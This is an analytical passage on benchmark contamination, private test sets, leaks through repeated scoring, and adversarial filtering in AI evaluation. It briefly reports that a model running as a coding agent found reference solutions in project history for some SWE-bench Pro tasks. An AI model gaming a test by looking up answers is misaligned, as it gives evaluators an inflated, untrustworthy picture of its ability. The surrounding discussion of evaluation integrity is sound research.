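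Morph compares the model's public score of 42.7% with its commercial score of 9.1%, a gap of almost 34 points, but the commercial score is unchanged from 2025. Deng and colleagues give 50 turns as their general limit but mention the $2 cap only for public runs. If the cap also applied to the commercial runs, the gap under equal limits was 8.5 points, and the other 25 came from giving the model more time and money on the public set alone.

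Newer models score much higher on the public tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, which keeps 642 of those tasks after further checks, Scale Labs lists Claude Opus 5 at 99.4%. Morph found no commercial score for that model, so outsiders can't tell whether the gap between public and commercial scores has closed.

Scale Labs allows a model on its leaderboards only the first time its developer encounters the prompts. If the company applied this rule strictly to the commercial set, each developer would get only one round of entries. But Morph's copy of the commercial leaderboard lists Claude Opus 4.1, from the original release, along with the later Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

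### Why the gap need not mean contamination

Scale AI's launch post treats the drop on commercial code as a test of "true generalization over memorization". Deng and colleagues, describing the same results, attribute it to the difficulty of finding one's way around company codebases. The formula from the first section shows why the scores can't settle the matter. Let p_pub and p_com be a model's success rates on the two sets without any leak, and suppose that only public tasks have leaked. Then

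gap = (p_pub − p_com) + f·m·(1 − p_pub)

The part in the first brackets is the difference in difficulty, and the rest is memory. For GPT-5.4, the gap is 15.7 points. If the two sets are equally hard, the model must have solved from memory about 28% of the public tasks it would otherwise have failed. If nothing has leaked, the commercial tasks are 15.7 points harder for it. Either explanation, or any mixture of the two, fits the gap.

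The public and commercial sets probably differ in difficulty. Deng and colleagues report that every model solved under 10% of the tasks from some public repositories, while some models solved over 50% from others, so another 18 codebases could easily average ten points lower. The builders also didn't match the sets. The public repositories provide 66 tasks each on average and the commercial ones about 15, although the paper gives a minimum of 50 per repository. Popular open-source projects also tend to have better documentation and more familiar conventions than a startup's internal code, and knowing those conventions helps a model without counting as contamination.

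Other private benchmarks show how much the difficulty of unseen code can vary. The data company Snowflake built SnowPR from 65 changes its engineers had made to the company's own software. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* reports that the best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, solved 62 of the 65 at least once in three attempts. Agents succeeded in 80% of attempts at changes in Java alone, but in 55% of attempts at changes that involved both Java and C++. Nearly all of these tasks come from one private codebase, so a leak is unlikely to explain the difference.

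By contrast, the best result in Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) was 38.8%, by Claude Fable 5.1. That benchmark uses private code licensed from companies and includes work on billing, taxes and customer migration. It has only ten tasks and reports the success rate over all attempts, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, they show that private code doesn't always lead to low scores, and that scores depend heavily on which tasks the builder chooses.

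Some of the gaps could also be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.1's gap of 4.9 points is about 1.8 times its standard error, just below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. GPT-5's gap of 10.2 points is 3.7 times its standard error, so chance is a poor explanation for it.

Comparing the gaps of different models is more informative, because a difference in difficulty that affects all models equally cancels out. GPT-5.4 leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 7.2 points on the public set but trails it by 3.7 on the commercial set. Its gap is therefore 10.9 points larger, slightly more than the margin of error of about 10 points implied by the published confidence intervals. More of the public set may have leaked to GPT-5.4, or GPT-5.4 may be weaker at the kind of software startups write, since models differ in which languages and projects they handle well.

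Scores are also harder to compare when models can look up answers during the test. Morph describes a report in which Claude Opus 4.6, running in mini-swe-agent, found reference solutions in the project history for 21 of 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks. This would raise a score even if none of the tasks had been in the training data.

A better test would change only the model's exposure to the code and keep the difficulty constant, as the disguised version of SWE-bench Verified was meant to do. Scale AI could also publish scores on its held-out tasks, which would at least reveal training on the public ones.

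### Tests built from real work

A company can also build a private test from its own customers' or employees' work. CursorBench is the internal test suite of Cursor, a code editor with AI agents. Its tasks come from real sessions in the editor, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results. The tasks are deliberately ambiguous, involve several files, and cover planning, finding bugs, and writing and reviewing code. Cursor tests most models at several levels of reasoning effort and publishes a correctness score for each, with the average cost, tokens and steps per task.

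CursorBench has an advantage over tasks taken from a project's history because it keeps real requests as they are, which is often vague, while SWE-bench Pro removes the ambiguity so that the tests will be fair. But outsiders can't examine CursorBench's tasks to check whether the grading is fair. Truong and colleagues warn of a conflict of interest when one company both builds a private benchmark and evaluates the models, and Cursor develops its own coding models. The same concern applies to Snowflake, which compares its own coding agent with its competitors' on SnowPR.

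Replit, whose agent builds software for people who don't write code, keeps about half of its benchmark private. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) describes 17 web products that an agent must build through 241 successive feature requests in total. A second AI agent then carries out test plans on each finished product in a browser, and the product counts as fully working only if every plan succeeds. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the test plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of their attempts. Replit released eight of the products with the grading software and held out nine. Outsiders can check the grader, and the hidden products can be used to test whether a model has been tuned to the public ones. However, the products imitate widely used software, so a model may know what a finished one should look like even if it has never seen the requests.

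OpenAI's GDPval, published in 2025, applies a similar approach to office and professional work. OpenAI recruited people with an average of 14 years' experience in 44 occupations and had them write tasks based on their own jobs, such as drafting a legal brief or preparing a nursing care plan. Each task includes the documents a worker would need and an example of the finished work. Other professionals compare the model's work with the human example without knowing which is which. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and OpenAI released 220 of them.

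New tasks written by working professionals are unlikely to be online already, and they often have no single correct answer to memorise. The 1,100 unreleased tasks are hidden from other developers, but OpenAI also trains models, so readers have to trust it to keep the tasks out of its own training data.

### ARC-AGI's levels of secrecy

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks that François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, began in 2019. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid into the second and apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the series, keeps separate sets of puzzles for different uses. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has 1,000 public training puzzles and three evaluation sets of 120 puzzles each.

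One evaluation set is public, so developers can test their own systems on it. The foundation uses the semi-private set to test commercial models that run on their developers' servers. It never publishes these puzzles, but the servers receive them, without the answers, during a test. The fully private set is for a contest on the website Kaggle. Entrants submit their programs and never see the puzzles. Kaggle runs the programs without internet access, so they cannot send the puzzles out.

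The strictest set can't be used to test leading commercial models because they can't run under the contest's conditions. As a compromise, the foundation tests them on the semi-private set, whose puzzles it doesn't publish. The foundation also used results from human test-takers to give the evaluation sets similar difficulty. A large drop from the public set to the semi-private one is therefore stronger evidence of contamination or tuning than the gap in SWE-bench Pro, where no one matched the sets for difficulty.

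### Third parties and encryption

If a model developer and a benchmark builder won't share the model and the test set with each other, they can give both to a third party they trust. Rajore and colleagues (2024) describe this arrangement and two technical alternatives for when no such party exists.

Confidential computing relies on a processor with a protected area that even the machine's owner can't read. The hardware produces a signed statement identifying the program running there. If the model's developer and the test's builder both accept that program, the developer sends the encrypted model and the builder sends the encrypted test. The program decrypts them inside the protected area, runs the test and releases only the score. Rajore and colleagues found that this added very little running time. Both sides must still trust the processor's manufacturer and assume that no one has found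 a way to read the protected area.

The other alternative uses cryptography in place of special hardware. Each side splits its secret numbers into random-looking shares. To hide a number x, for example, its owner picks a random number r, keeps r and sends the other side

x − r (mod N)

where N is a fixed large number. If r is equally likely to be any number from 0 to N − 1, the share reveals nothing about x. The two sides can add hidden numbers by adding their shares separately, but to multiply them they have to exchange messages. Language models do billions of multiplications for each token, so this is much slower than an ordinary test. Rajore and colleagues call the cost manageable.

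| Arrangement | Anyone can see | The tested model's developer can also see | Hidden from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, public | Tasks, code, tests, gold patches | Nothing more | Nothing |
| SWE-bench Pro, held-out | Original repositories | Descriptions sent during a test | Full task list and scores |
| SWE-bench Pro, commercial | Scores | Descriptions and files the agent opens | Tests, gold patches, rest of the code |
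| CursorBench | Scores, costs, steps | Requests and code sent during a test | Grading material |
| GDPval | 220 tasks | Other prompts and documents sent during a test | Human examples for unreleased tasks |
| ARC-AGI, semi-private | Scores | Puzzles sent during a test | Answers |
| ARC-AGI, fully private | Scores | Nothing more | Puzzles and answers |
| Third-party or encrypted test | Scores | Nothing more | Items and answers |

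The GDPval row applies to developers other than OpenAI, which can see everything.

Al-Lawati and colleagues object that private evaluation makes it harder for others to verify results. They propose publishing the test in a form that models can answer but can't learn from. When a language model reads a question, it stores lists of numbers for each token, called keys and values, and uses them to write the answer. Standard training needs the tokens themselves, so the test's creator could run the questions through one widely available model and publish the stored numbers and the answers, but not the text of the questions. Developers of other models would then translate the numbers into a form their own models can use.

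The proposal requires that no one can easily recover the questions from the numbers, which may be difficult. In the first layer of a standard language model, a token's keys and values depend only on the token and its position. Anyone with a copy of the model could calculate them for every token in its vocabulary and look for matches, so the builder would have to disguise the keys and values without making the question unusable. The translation between models would also have to be very accurate, or a low score might reflect a poor translation rather than a lack of ability.

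## How private benchmarks leak and what they leave out

The organisers of an event at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, argued that contamination becomes "impossible by design" if a benchmark's items never become public, its builder runs every test under controlled conditions, and new items keep replacing old ones. Few private benchmarks meet all three requirements. The owner of the material may train a model on it, a sponsor may have a copy, and the developer of a hosted model receives the questions during every test. Repeated scoring can also make a test less informative, even if no outsider sees its items.

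### Owners, sponsors and licences

In July 2026, Cursor released Grok 4.5, a model it trained jointly with SpaceXAI, the company behind the Grok models. Cursor disclosed in a footnote to its announcement, *Introducing Grok 4.5*, that an earlier snapshot of its codebase had accidentally entered the training data and given the model an advantage on CursorBench. Cursor said the exact impact was unclear and left the CursorBench score out of the announcement. It has removed the snapshot from the data for future models and is working on a larger update to the benchmark.

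How much the snapshot helped Grok 4.5 depends on what it contained. If a task asks for a change to Cursor's own code and the snapshot dates from after that change, the model may have trained on the finished solution. An older snapshot would only have shown it how the project is organised. Cursor also trained the model on trillions of tokens of data from its editor, including exchanges between programmers and AI agents. CursorBench's tasks come from real sessions in that editor, so even without the snapshot, the model had many similar requests in its training data. Unlike a memorised solution, which helps only on the test, training on those requests should also make the model more useful to the editor's users.

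A company has good reason to train a model on its own code, because it wants the model to work well on that code. Its private code is therefore safer for testing other developers' models than for testing its own. Even then, a startup that sells its code to a benchmark builder could also sell it to a model developer, unless the contract forbids it.

A benchmark's sponsor may have access too. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred difficult mathematics problems, most of them unpublished, that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. When Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024, it didn't disclose that OpenAI had paid for it, because their agreement required OpenAI's permission. OpenAI gave permission shortly before announcing its o3 model, which set a record on the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned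 300 problems, owned them and had access to the solutions, apart from a planned holdout of 50. Many of the mathematicians hadn't known about the arrangement.

Epoch AI said on the LessWrong page *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to use the material in training. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI kept to the agreement. Even without training on the problems, a developer that has them and their answers can score every version of a model during development and keep the best one.

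The holdout allows a partial check. Epoch AI planned to give OpenAI the questions but not the solutions for the 50 held-out problems. By the time Epoch AI published *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had all 290 problems in the three easier tiers and the solutions to 237 of them. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those 237 and 42% of the 53 whose solutions Epoch AI had kept. In Tier 4, the hardest, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems, with their solutions. There the model did better on the held-out problems, solving 55% of them and 25% of the 28 OpenAI had.

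Epoch AI reports that neither difference is statistically significant. With only 53 held-out solutions in the easier tiers, a gap would need to reach about 15 points to pass the usual threshold, so this check could easily miss an advantage of 5 or 10 points. An earlier result also gives no sign of a leak. Of the eight Tier 4 problems that GPT-5 Pro solved at least once in two runs, five were in the held-out set, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

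Some of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks ended up in training data despite copyleft licences, although no model that OpenAI probed could reproduce a complete gold patch.

### What reaches the developer's servers

Truong and colleagues note that a developer can keep every test question that reaches its servers, whereas people who sit an exam remember little of it. These questions may not be hard to find among millions of other requests. For example, Epoch AI publishes the exact instructions it puts before each FrontierMath problem to show how it runs the test. A developer could search its logs for that wording, though there is no public evidence that any developer has done so.

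Logged questions without their answers are more useful to a developer for some tests than for others. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days, so a developer that wanted to train on logged problems would first have to pay a lot for the answers. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) describes a private test in which a model judges whether a sentence in one of 30 languages is grammatical. A competent speaker could label a logged sentence in seconds, so those answers would cost very little.

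M-GATE also asks models to translate English sentences into another language and back. Three language models from different providers then compare the result with the original. The builders therefore don't have to hire translators for every run, but the English sentences may also be exposed to the judges' providers. Burkert and colleagues tested 53 models in 82 configurations, so providers have already had many chances to log the items. They mention earlier proposals to demand that providers guarantee they won't train on test data, but outsiders can't verify such a guarantee.

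Chatbot Arena gives some idea of how valuable logged prompts can be. Visitors to this public website ask two unnamed models a question and vote for the better answer, and the site ranks models by these votes. The questions are private in the sense that nobody can know them in advance, but the models' developers can collect them as they arrive. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) estimates that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with freely downloadable parameters had together received under 30%.

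To measure the benefit, the researchers fine-tuned a model on a fixed amount of data, of which 0%, 30% or 70% came from the Arena. Arena data improved the win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test with similar questions, by up to 112%, more than doubling it, but did little for the model on other tasks. The site's organisers, now called Arena, object that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by a language model, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters. *The Leaderboard Illusion* cites a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard results and human votes, but that may not hold for models trained specifically on Arena questions. The experiment is better evidence that developers can tune a model to a certain kind of question than that this tuning would raise its rank on the website by a given number of places.

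Truong and colleagues recommend replacing hidden items regularly and limiting how often any model sees the same ones. Both measures make logged questions less useful, but they require the benchmark's builder to have a steady supply of new items.

### Leaks through repeated scoring

A private test can also produce inflated scores without revealing any items. Suppose that a developer has N versions of a model, runs them all on a hidden test and releases the one with the highest score. Each score reflects both ability and luck, and the winner will usually have been lucky. If every version has the same true score μ, and chance moves each score independently by a standard deviation of σ, the highest score will on average be

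μ + σ·e_N

Here e_N is the average of the largest of N random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For ten draws it is about 1.54. If ten versions are equally good and the noise is 3 points, the best score will be about 1.54 × 3 = 4.6 points too high on average. On a new test, the winner would score μ on average.

| Versions tested | e_N | Average inflation with noise of 3 points |
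|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.6 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 5.6 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 6.7 |

The first few versions add most of the inflation. Going from 10 versions to 50 adds only about 2 points.

Noise of 3 points is realistic for a small private test, since it is the standard error of a 50% score on 276 tasks. With independent noise of that size, picking the best of ten versions of a model inflates the score by 4.6 points on average. But versions of one model tend to fail on the same tasks, so some of their noise is shared, and only the noise that differs between versions inflates the best score. If half the variance is shared, the inflation falls to 3.3 points.

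If the versions also differ in ability, some of the winner's lead is real. If their true scores also have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the noise is again independent, the best of ten will score about 6.5 points above the average version. Half of that lead will be real and would, on average, remain on a new test.

The best-known dispute over this practice concerns Chatbot Arena. Developers can test unreleased models there under false names, and the site publishes scores only for models that become publicly available. *The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 27 private versions from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google between January and March 2025. Another 16 from Meta appeared on the site's separate ranking for models that handle images.

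In a simulation, testing 20 versions and keeping the best raised the expected rating by about 50 points, though a summary box in the same paper gives about 100 points for ten versions. On the usual rating scale, a model with a 50-point lead wins about 57% of direct contests, excluding ties.

The researchers also tried it on the website itself, submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling the organisers they were the same. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different candidate versions of a larger Aya model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

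Arena replied that the identical copies' scores don't differ by more than chance allows, because their margins of error, about 20 points each, overlap. Those margins correspond to noise of roughly 10 points, so two identical copies should differ by about 12 points on average, and a gap of 17 is unremarkable. Arena is right about this, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer that can publish the higher of the two scores benefits from such chance differences.

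The organisers have a stronger case on the size of the effect. They put the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and call the variance in the simulation arbitrary. By the formula above, the estimates depend heavily on that variance. A gain of 50 points from 20 versions requires their scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points, while a gain of 11 points from 50 versions implies a standard deviation of only about 5. With the noise in the Aya experiment, the best of 20 identical copies would gain a little under 20 points. Developers' versions presumably differ in quality too, which would increase the total gain, but part of that gain would reflect a better model. Arena argues that helping developers find their best model is one of the site's purposes.

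The organisers also point out that the bias shrinks as visitors cast new votes after a model's release. If a model has 3,000 votes from before its release and 2,000 from after, and all count equally, a bias of 11 points falls to 6.6. Arena promised that if a developer tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. Ignoring the votes from before the release would remove the bias at once, but the score would be less precise in the first days.

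The two sides also disagree about fairness. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found no private tests by academic groups and concludes that only certain companies knew they could submit many versions. Arena replies that its policy has been public since March 2024, that any developer may submit as many models as the site can handle, and that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Willison was disappointed with the organisers' first response because it didn't address what he considered the main problem. If a developer tests dozens of models and leaves the lower scores unpublished, the public doesn't learn how many models were tested or how the others scored.

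A private benchmark with fixed items is more vulnerable to lucky scores than the Arena, because no new votes arrive to correct them. Every model on SWE-bench Pro's commercial set faces the same 276 tasks, and a model version that happens to suit them keeps its advantage until someone writes new ones. Builders can use a first-encounter rule like Scale Labs'. They can also split the test as Kaggle contests do, a solution Truong and colleagues describe. Entrants can check their progress on one part, and a separate hidden part decides the final ranking.

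### Small sets and missing kinds of work

The need for permission also limits what a private benchmark can cover. SWE-bench Pro's commercial code comes from startups that were willing to sell it. A bank or hospital may run much older and larger systems, but it has little reason to license the code and may not be allowed to. A model's score on startup code is weak evidence of how well it would handle those systems.

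Secrecy can also let a benchmark include material that a public test could not. HELM, a collection of tests from Stanford, publishes nearly all its questions and results, but Truong and colleagues note that it withholds some medical test items to protect patients' confidentiality.

Private sets also tend to be small, which makes their scores less precise. For a model that solves half the tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is ±5.9 points on SWE-bench Pro's 276 commercial tasks and ±3.6 on its 731 public ones. It would be about ±12 points on the 65 tasks of Snowflake's SnowPR and about ±31 on the ten tasks of Real-SWE. Running each task several times reduces the noise between attempts but doesn't make the tasks more representative.

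These margins treat every task as independent, but a model that copes badly with one project's code will probably fail several tasks from it. If each repository supplies k tasks and results within a repository have a correlation of ρ, the margin grows by a factor of

√(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The commercial set has about 15 tasks per codebase and the public set about 66. Assuming a correlation ρ of 0.1 between results on tasks from the same codebase, the margins of error become ±9.2 points for the commercial set and ±10 for the public one. The public set loses its advantage because its 731 tasks come from only 11 projects. A benchmark builder who wants to know how models perform on unfamiliar code would often learn more by licensing another codebase than by adding tasks from the same ones.

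Comparisons between two models are usually more precise than these margins suggest, because both models attempt the same tasks and tend to fail the same ones.

### Checking tests that outsiders can't see

Anyone can check a public benchmark for errors. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly faulty, based on their instructions, tests and several models' attempts. AI agents with access to the code and software environment then examined each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This method found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the set. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that passed the filter, so the true total could be higher.

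Many of the faults resembled those in SWE-bench Verified, but some task descriptions also pointed models towards the wrong behaviour. Other tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete solution could pass. The agents named weak tests as the problem in 4.1% of all tasks, and the engineers did so in 9.4%. OpenAI withdrew its February recommendation of SWE-bench Pro.

A model can sometimes pass a broken task. OpenAI reports that the best score on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The higher score means about 587 solved tasks, but the agents counted only 531 sound ones, so the leading model must have passed at least 56 that they labeled broken. Weak tests could account for about 30 of these. For the rest, the model may have guessed the missing details or remembered the gold patch, or the reviewers may have judged some tasks too harshly. The audit doesn't separate these explanations.

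Outsiders can't repeat this audit on the commercial set because they don't have access to its task descriptions, tests, gold patches and software environments. Scale AI built both sets in much the same way, so the commercial set may contain a similar share of faulty tasks. At 30%, about 83 of its 276 tasks would be broken, but the true number could be much lower or higher.

FrontierMath shows how long errors can survive in a private set. Epoch AI had a second group of reviewers check a random sample of the problems, and estimated that about 1 in 20 contained errors. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third, according to a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The corrected version, released in June, fixed 135 of the original 350 problems and dropped another 12, or 42% in total. Epoch AI found these errors itself. Other mathematicians might have noticed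 them earlier, but Epoch AI had published only 12 of the problems.

Secrecy wasn't the only reason for the delay, since public benchmarks also had serious faults for a long time. Outsiders could have looked for errors in SWE-bench Verified for 18 months before OpenAI published its findings. OpenAI notes that AI models have only recently become good enough to inspect tests and solutions in such depth.

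Truong and colleagues argue for a compromise, with hidden content and a public design, but first set out the case for complete openness. Supporters of openness argue that any hidden part of a benchmark may conceal bias and favours whoever has privileged access. They think builders should deal with contamination by adding new items, not by hiding old ones. Truong and colleagues also describe a conflict of interest at Scale AI, which sells training data to developers and ranks their models. If the tasks in its private tests resemble those it sells, its customers' models may do better even if no item has leaked, and readers can't check for this without seeing the tests.

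Supporters of private tests reply that a trusted auditor can inspect the items for everyone else. Independent specialists already do this for the SAT, checking how questions perform and whether they are fair to different groups. NIST has an advantage in face recognition because it is a government institute with no commercial stake in the results. Scale AI has announced plans for outside review of its private tests. An auditor could repeat OpenAI's procedure on the commercial set and publish only the share of broken tasks, without revealing code. That would answer the most important question about the set's quality, but readers would have to trust the auditor's judgement because they couldn't examine the disputed cases.

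Such an audit would need engineers with time to review the code and permission from the startups that own it. It could also create a new leak. OpenAI's investigating agents, built on its coding system Codex, worked with the tests and gold patches. If an auditor used a hosted model in the same way, the model's developer would receive the tests and patches, which an ordinary run of the benchmark withholds. To avoid this, the auditor would have to run a model on its own machines or rely on human reviewers alone.

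## Adversarial filtering: choosing questions that current models fail

A private test avoids leaks by hiding its items, but outsiders can't check them. Adversarial filtering lets a builder publish the items. The builder tries each candidate question on one or more existing models, called filter models, and discards those they already answer correctly. Researchers developed the method in 2018 to remove questions that models could answer from stylistic clues without understanding them. Builders now use it mainly to make tests hard enough for the best models, and its effect on contamination is largely a side benefit.

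### Wrong answers that a classifier can't spot

People who write wrong answers for a multiple-choice test tend to leave clues, such as differences in length or word choice from the right answers. A model can learn these clues and ignore the question. To prevent this, *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) used a language model to write the wrong answers and other models to remove the ones that were easy to spot.

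Each SWAG question describes a scene from a video, such as a woman taking a seat at a piano, and offers four endings to choose from. The right ending is normally the video's real next caption. For each scene, the language model generated 1,023 possible wrong endings, and the filtering algorithm started with nine of them. It split the scenes at random into 80% for training and 20% for testing, and trained a classifier on the training scenes to tell real endings from machine-written ones. In the test scenes, it identified wrong endings that the classifier rated less likely than the real one, and replaced two per scene with endings that the classifier scored higher. Then it repeated the process with a new random split.

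The classifier combined four simple models that used features such as length and common words. Over many rounds, its accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly chance. Online workers then removed gibberish and any machine-written ending they judged the best option. People answered 88% of the resulting questions correctly, while the best models of the time answered less than 60% correctly.

BERT, a stronger language model from Google, soon scored over 86%. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) showed that BERT relied heavily on clues the original classifiers had missed. Guessing would give 25%, but BERT still scored 74.8% when it was given the four endings without the scene, and 60.4% when the researchers also shuffled the words within each ending.

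They then reran the filter with BERT as the classifier. On endings from the old language model, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%, because that model's writing differed too much from a person's for any selection to hide it. On endings from GPT, an early OpenAI model, it fell below 30%. The new benchmark, HellaSwag, therefore used GPT to write the endings and BERT to select them. People scored 95.6% on HellaSwag, while BERT scored 47.3% even after training on tens of thousands of the benchmark's examples. Zellers and colleagues concluded that benchmarks have to evolve along with the models, since a filter can remove only the clues that its model detects.

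### AFLite, step by step

WinoGrande, another test of everyday reasoning from 2019, used a filter that removed whole questions. The test imitates the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 questions that experts wrote in pairs. In one pair, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too large or too small, and the reader must say which object "it" means. Changing that one word reverses the answer, which should make simple word associations useless, but models still scored about 90% on a variant of the challenge.

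Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, collected 77,000 new questions from online workers, and 53,000 of them passed a check by other workers. The team used 6,000 of these to tune RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, and then discarded them. RoBERTa turned each of the remaining 47,000 questions into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. The filtering algorithm, AFLite, works on these embeddings:

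1. Choose 10,000 questions at random and train a simple linear classifier to predict the correct option from the embedding.
2. Use this classifier to predict the answers to all the other questions.
3. Repeat both steps with new random choices until 64 classifiers have made their predictions.
4. Give each question a predictability score:

score = correct predictions of its answer / all predictions of its answer

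5. Remove the 500 questions with the highest scores, but none that scores below 0.75.
6. Start again with the questions that are left. Stop when a round removes fewer than 500 or when fewer than 10,000 remain.

In the first round, a typical question lies outside the training selection of about 50 of the 64 classifiers. If 40 of those 50 predict its answer correctly, it scores 0.80 and AFLite may remove it. A linear classifier only adds up weighted numbers, so it can hardly have reasoned about the situation. A high score therefore suggests that the embedding contains a clue to the answer. One flagged question asks which toys "them" refers to in a sentence about a monkey that enjoyed some balls and ignored some blocks because "he found them exciting". Matching the positive word to the toys the monkey enjoyed is enough to answer it. AFLite kept a sentence in which Robert woke up at 9:00 and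 Samuel at 6:00, "so he had less time to get ready for school".

About a quarter of the questions, 12,282, remained after filtering. People scored 94.0% on them and the best model 79.1%. A later system reached 91.2%. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) says this came "despite little progress in commonsense reasoning". It also notes that AFLite often removed only one question of a pair. This weakens the original design, in which a model that relied on word associations would get one question in each pair right and the other wrong.

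### Writers who try to fool a model

A builder can also ask people to write questions that a model gets wrong, rather than filter existing ones. In *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), online workers received a short passage and one of three labels: definitely correct, definitely incorrect, or neither. They had to write a statement that fit the label but that the model would classify differently. After each attempt they saw the probability the model gave each label, and they had up to five tries in the first round and ten in later ones. In one passage, a goose ran onto a rugby pitch while the crowd chanted its name. The worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This follows from the passage, but the model chose "neither".

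An apparent mistake by the model may be the writer's mistake, so at least two people had to agree on the label before an item counted. The test sets contain only items on which the model's error was confirmed this way. Some writers contributed only to the test sets, so that a model couldn't score higher by learning their habits in training.

After each round, Nie and colleagues trained a stronger model on the new examples and had the writers try to fool it. From the second round on, they switched at random between several versions of the model, because writers might exploit the quirks of a single version. Confirmed model errors fell from 18.3% of all examples in the first round to 8.1% in the second, and the average time needed to find one rose from just over three minutes to nearly six. In the third round, which added news, fiction and transcripts of speech, the error rate was 8.6%.

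*Dynabench* (2021) introduced a web platform where people try, over several rounds, to write examples that the best available models get wrong. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) extended the platform so that developers submit their models to be run in the cloud. Like Kaggle's handling of the ARC-AGI contest, this could keep new test items away from a model's developer, but only if the developer agrees to hand over the model.

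### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) applies the method to leading commercial models, using questions written by experts. Scale AI built it with the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics, covered over a hundred subjects and competed for $500,000 in prizes. About 24% of the final questions are multiple-choice, with five or more options. The rest require a short, exact answer.

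Contributors to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) could submit a question only after several AI models had tried it. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted every question, and OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview also attempted those without images. GPT-4o then compared each response with the contributor's answer. An exact-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right.

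The allowance for one correct answer matters because models can guess. Suppose six models choose independently and at random among five options. All six will be wrong only 26% of the time (0.8⁶), so a rule that allowed no correct answers would reject about three quarters of the questions that no model could answer without guessing. If one correct answer is allowed, 66% of them pass. The main text of the paper states the rule differently, requiring the models to do worse on average than random guessing. With six models and five options, both versions allow one correct answer, since one in six is 17% and guessing gives 20%. For questions with images, only the first version allows it, because one correct answer from four models is 25%.

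*Nature* published a later version of the paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), which gives the number of questions left after each stage.

| Stage | Left afterwards |
|---|---|
| Contributors try questions on the filter models | More than 70,000 logged attempts |
| Filter models fail | About 13,000 submissions |
| Experts review and help to refine | 6,000 candidates |
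| Organisers and selected experts approve | 2,500 public questions and a private set |

The 70,000 attempts probably include repeated tries at the same question. If a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to change the question, for example by adding answer options. The contributor could then test it again.

All the reviewers had a graduate degree in their field. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews, with a score from 0 to 5 and suggestions for improvement. The organisers estimated that a review would take three to five minutes and didn't expect reviewers to check a solution if doing so would take more than five. For the second round, they picked reviewers whose earlier work had been especially thorough. These reviewers scored the questions again on a new scale, and the organisers made the final choice. Phan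 and colleagues explain that a question can stump a model without testing advanced knowledge. The second scale therefore called for a low score if a question was hard only because it required a calculator or running code, which the filter models didn't have.

After the release, the organisers paid for reports of errors and recruited students to solve a sample of the questions in full. They also looked for questions that a model answered correctly with a search tool but not without one, and removed those whose answers were easy to find online.

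The four main filter models still scored between 2.7% and 8.0% on the finished test. Each had already failed every question once, apart from the allowance for multiple-choice questions, but a model's answers vary from run to run. If six models each have a one-in-ten chance of solving a question, there is a 53% chance that all six fail it and it stays in the test. Each model then has the same one-in-ten chance of solving it on the second attempt.

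### Filtering with people, and with other models

*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises how people performed on GPQA, a set of science questions. Experts in a question's field answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, even with unrestricted web access and an average of over 30 minutes per question. Guessing would give 25%. The hardest subset, GPQA Diamond, contains the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong.

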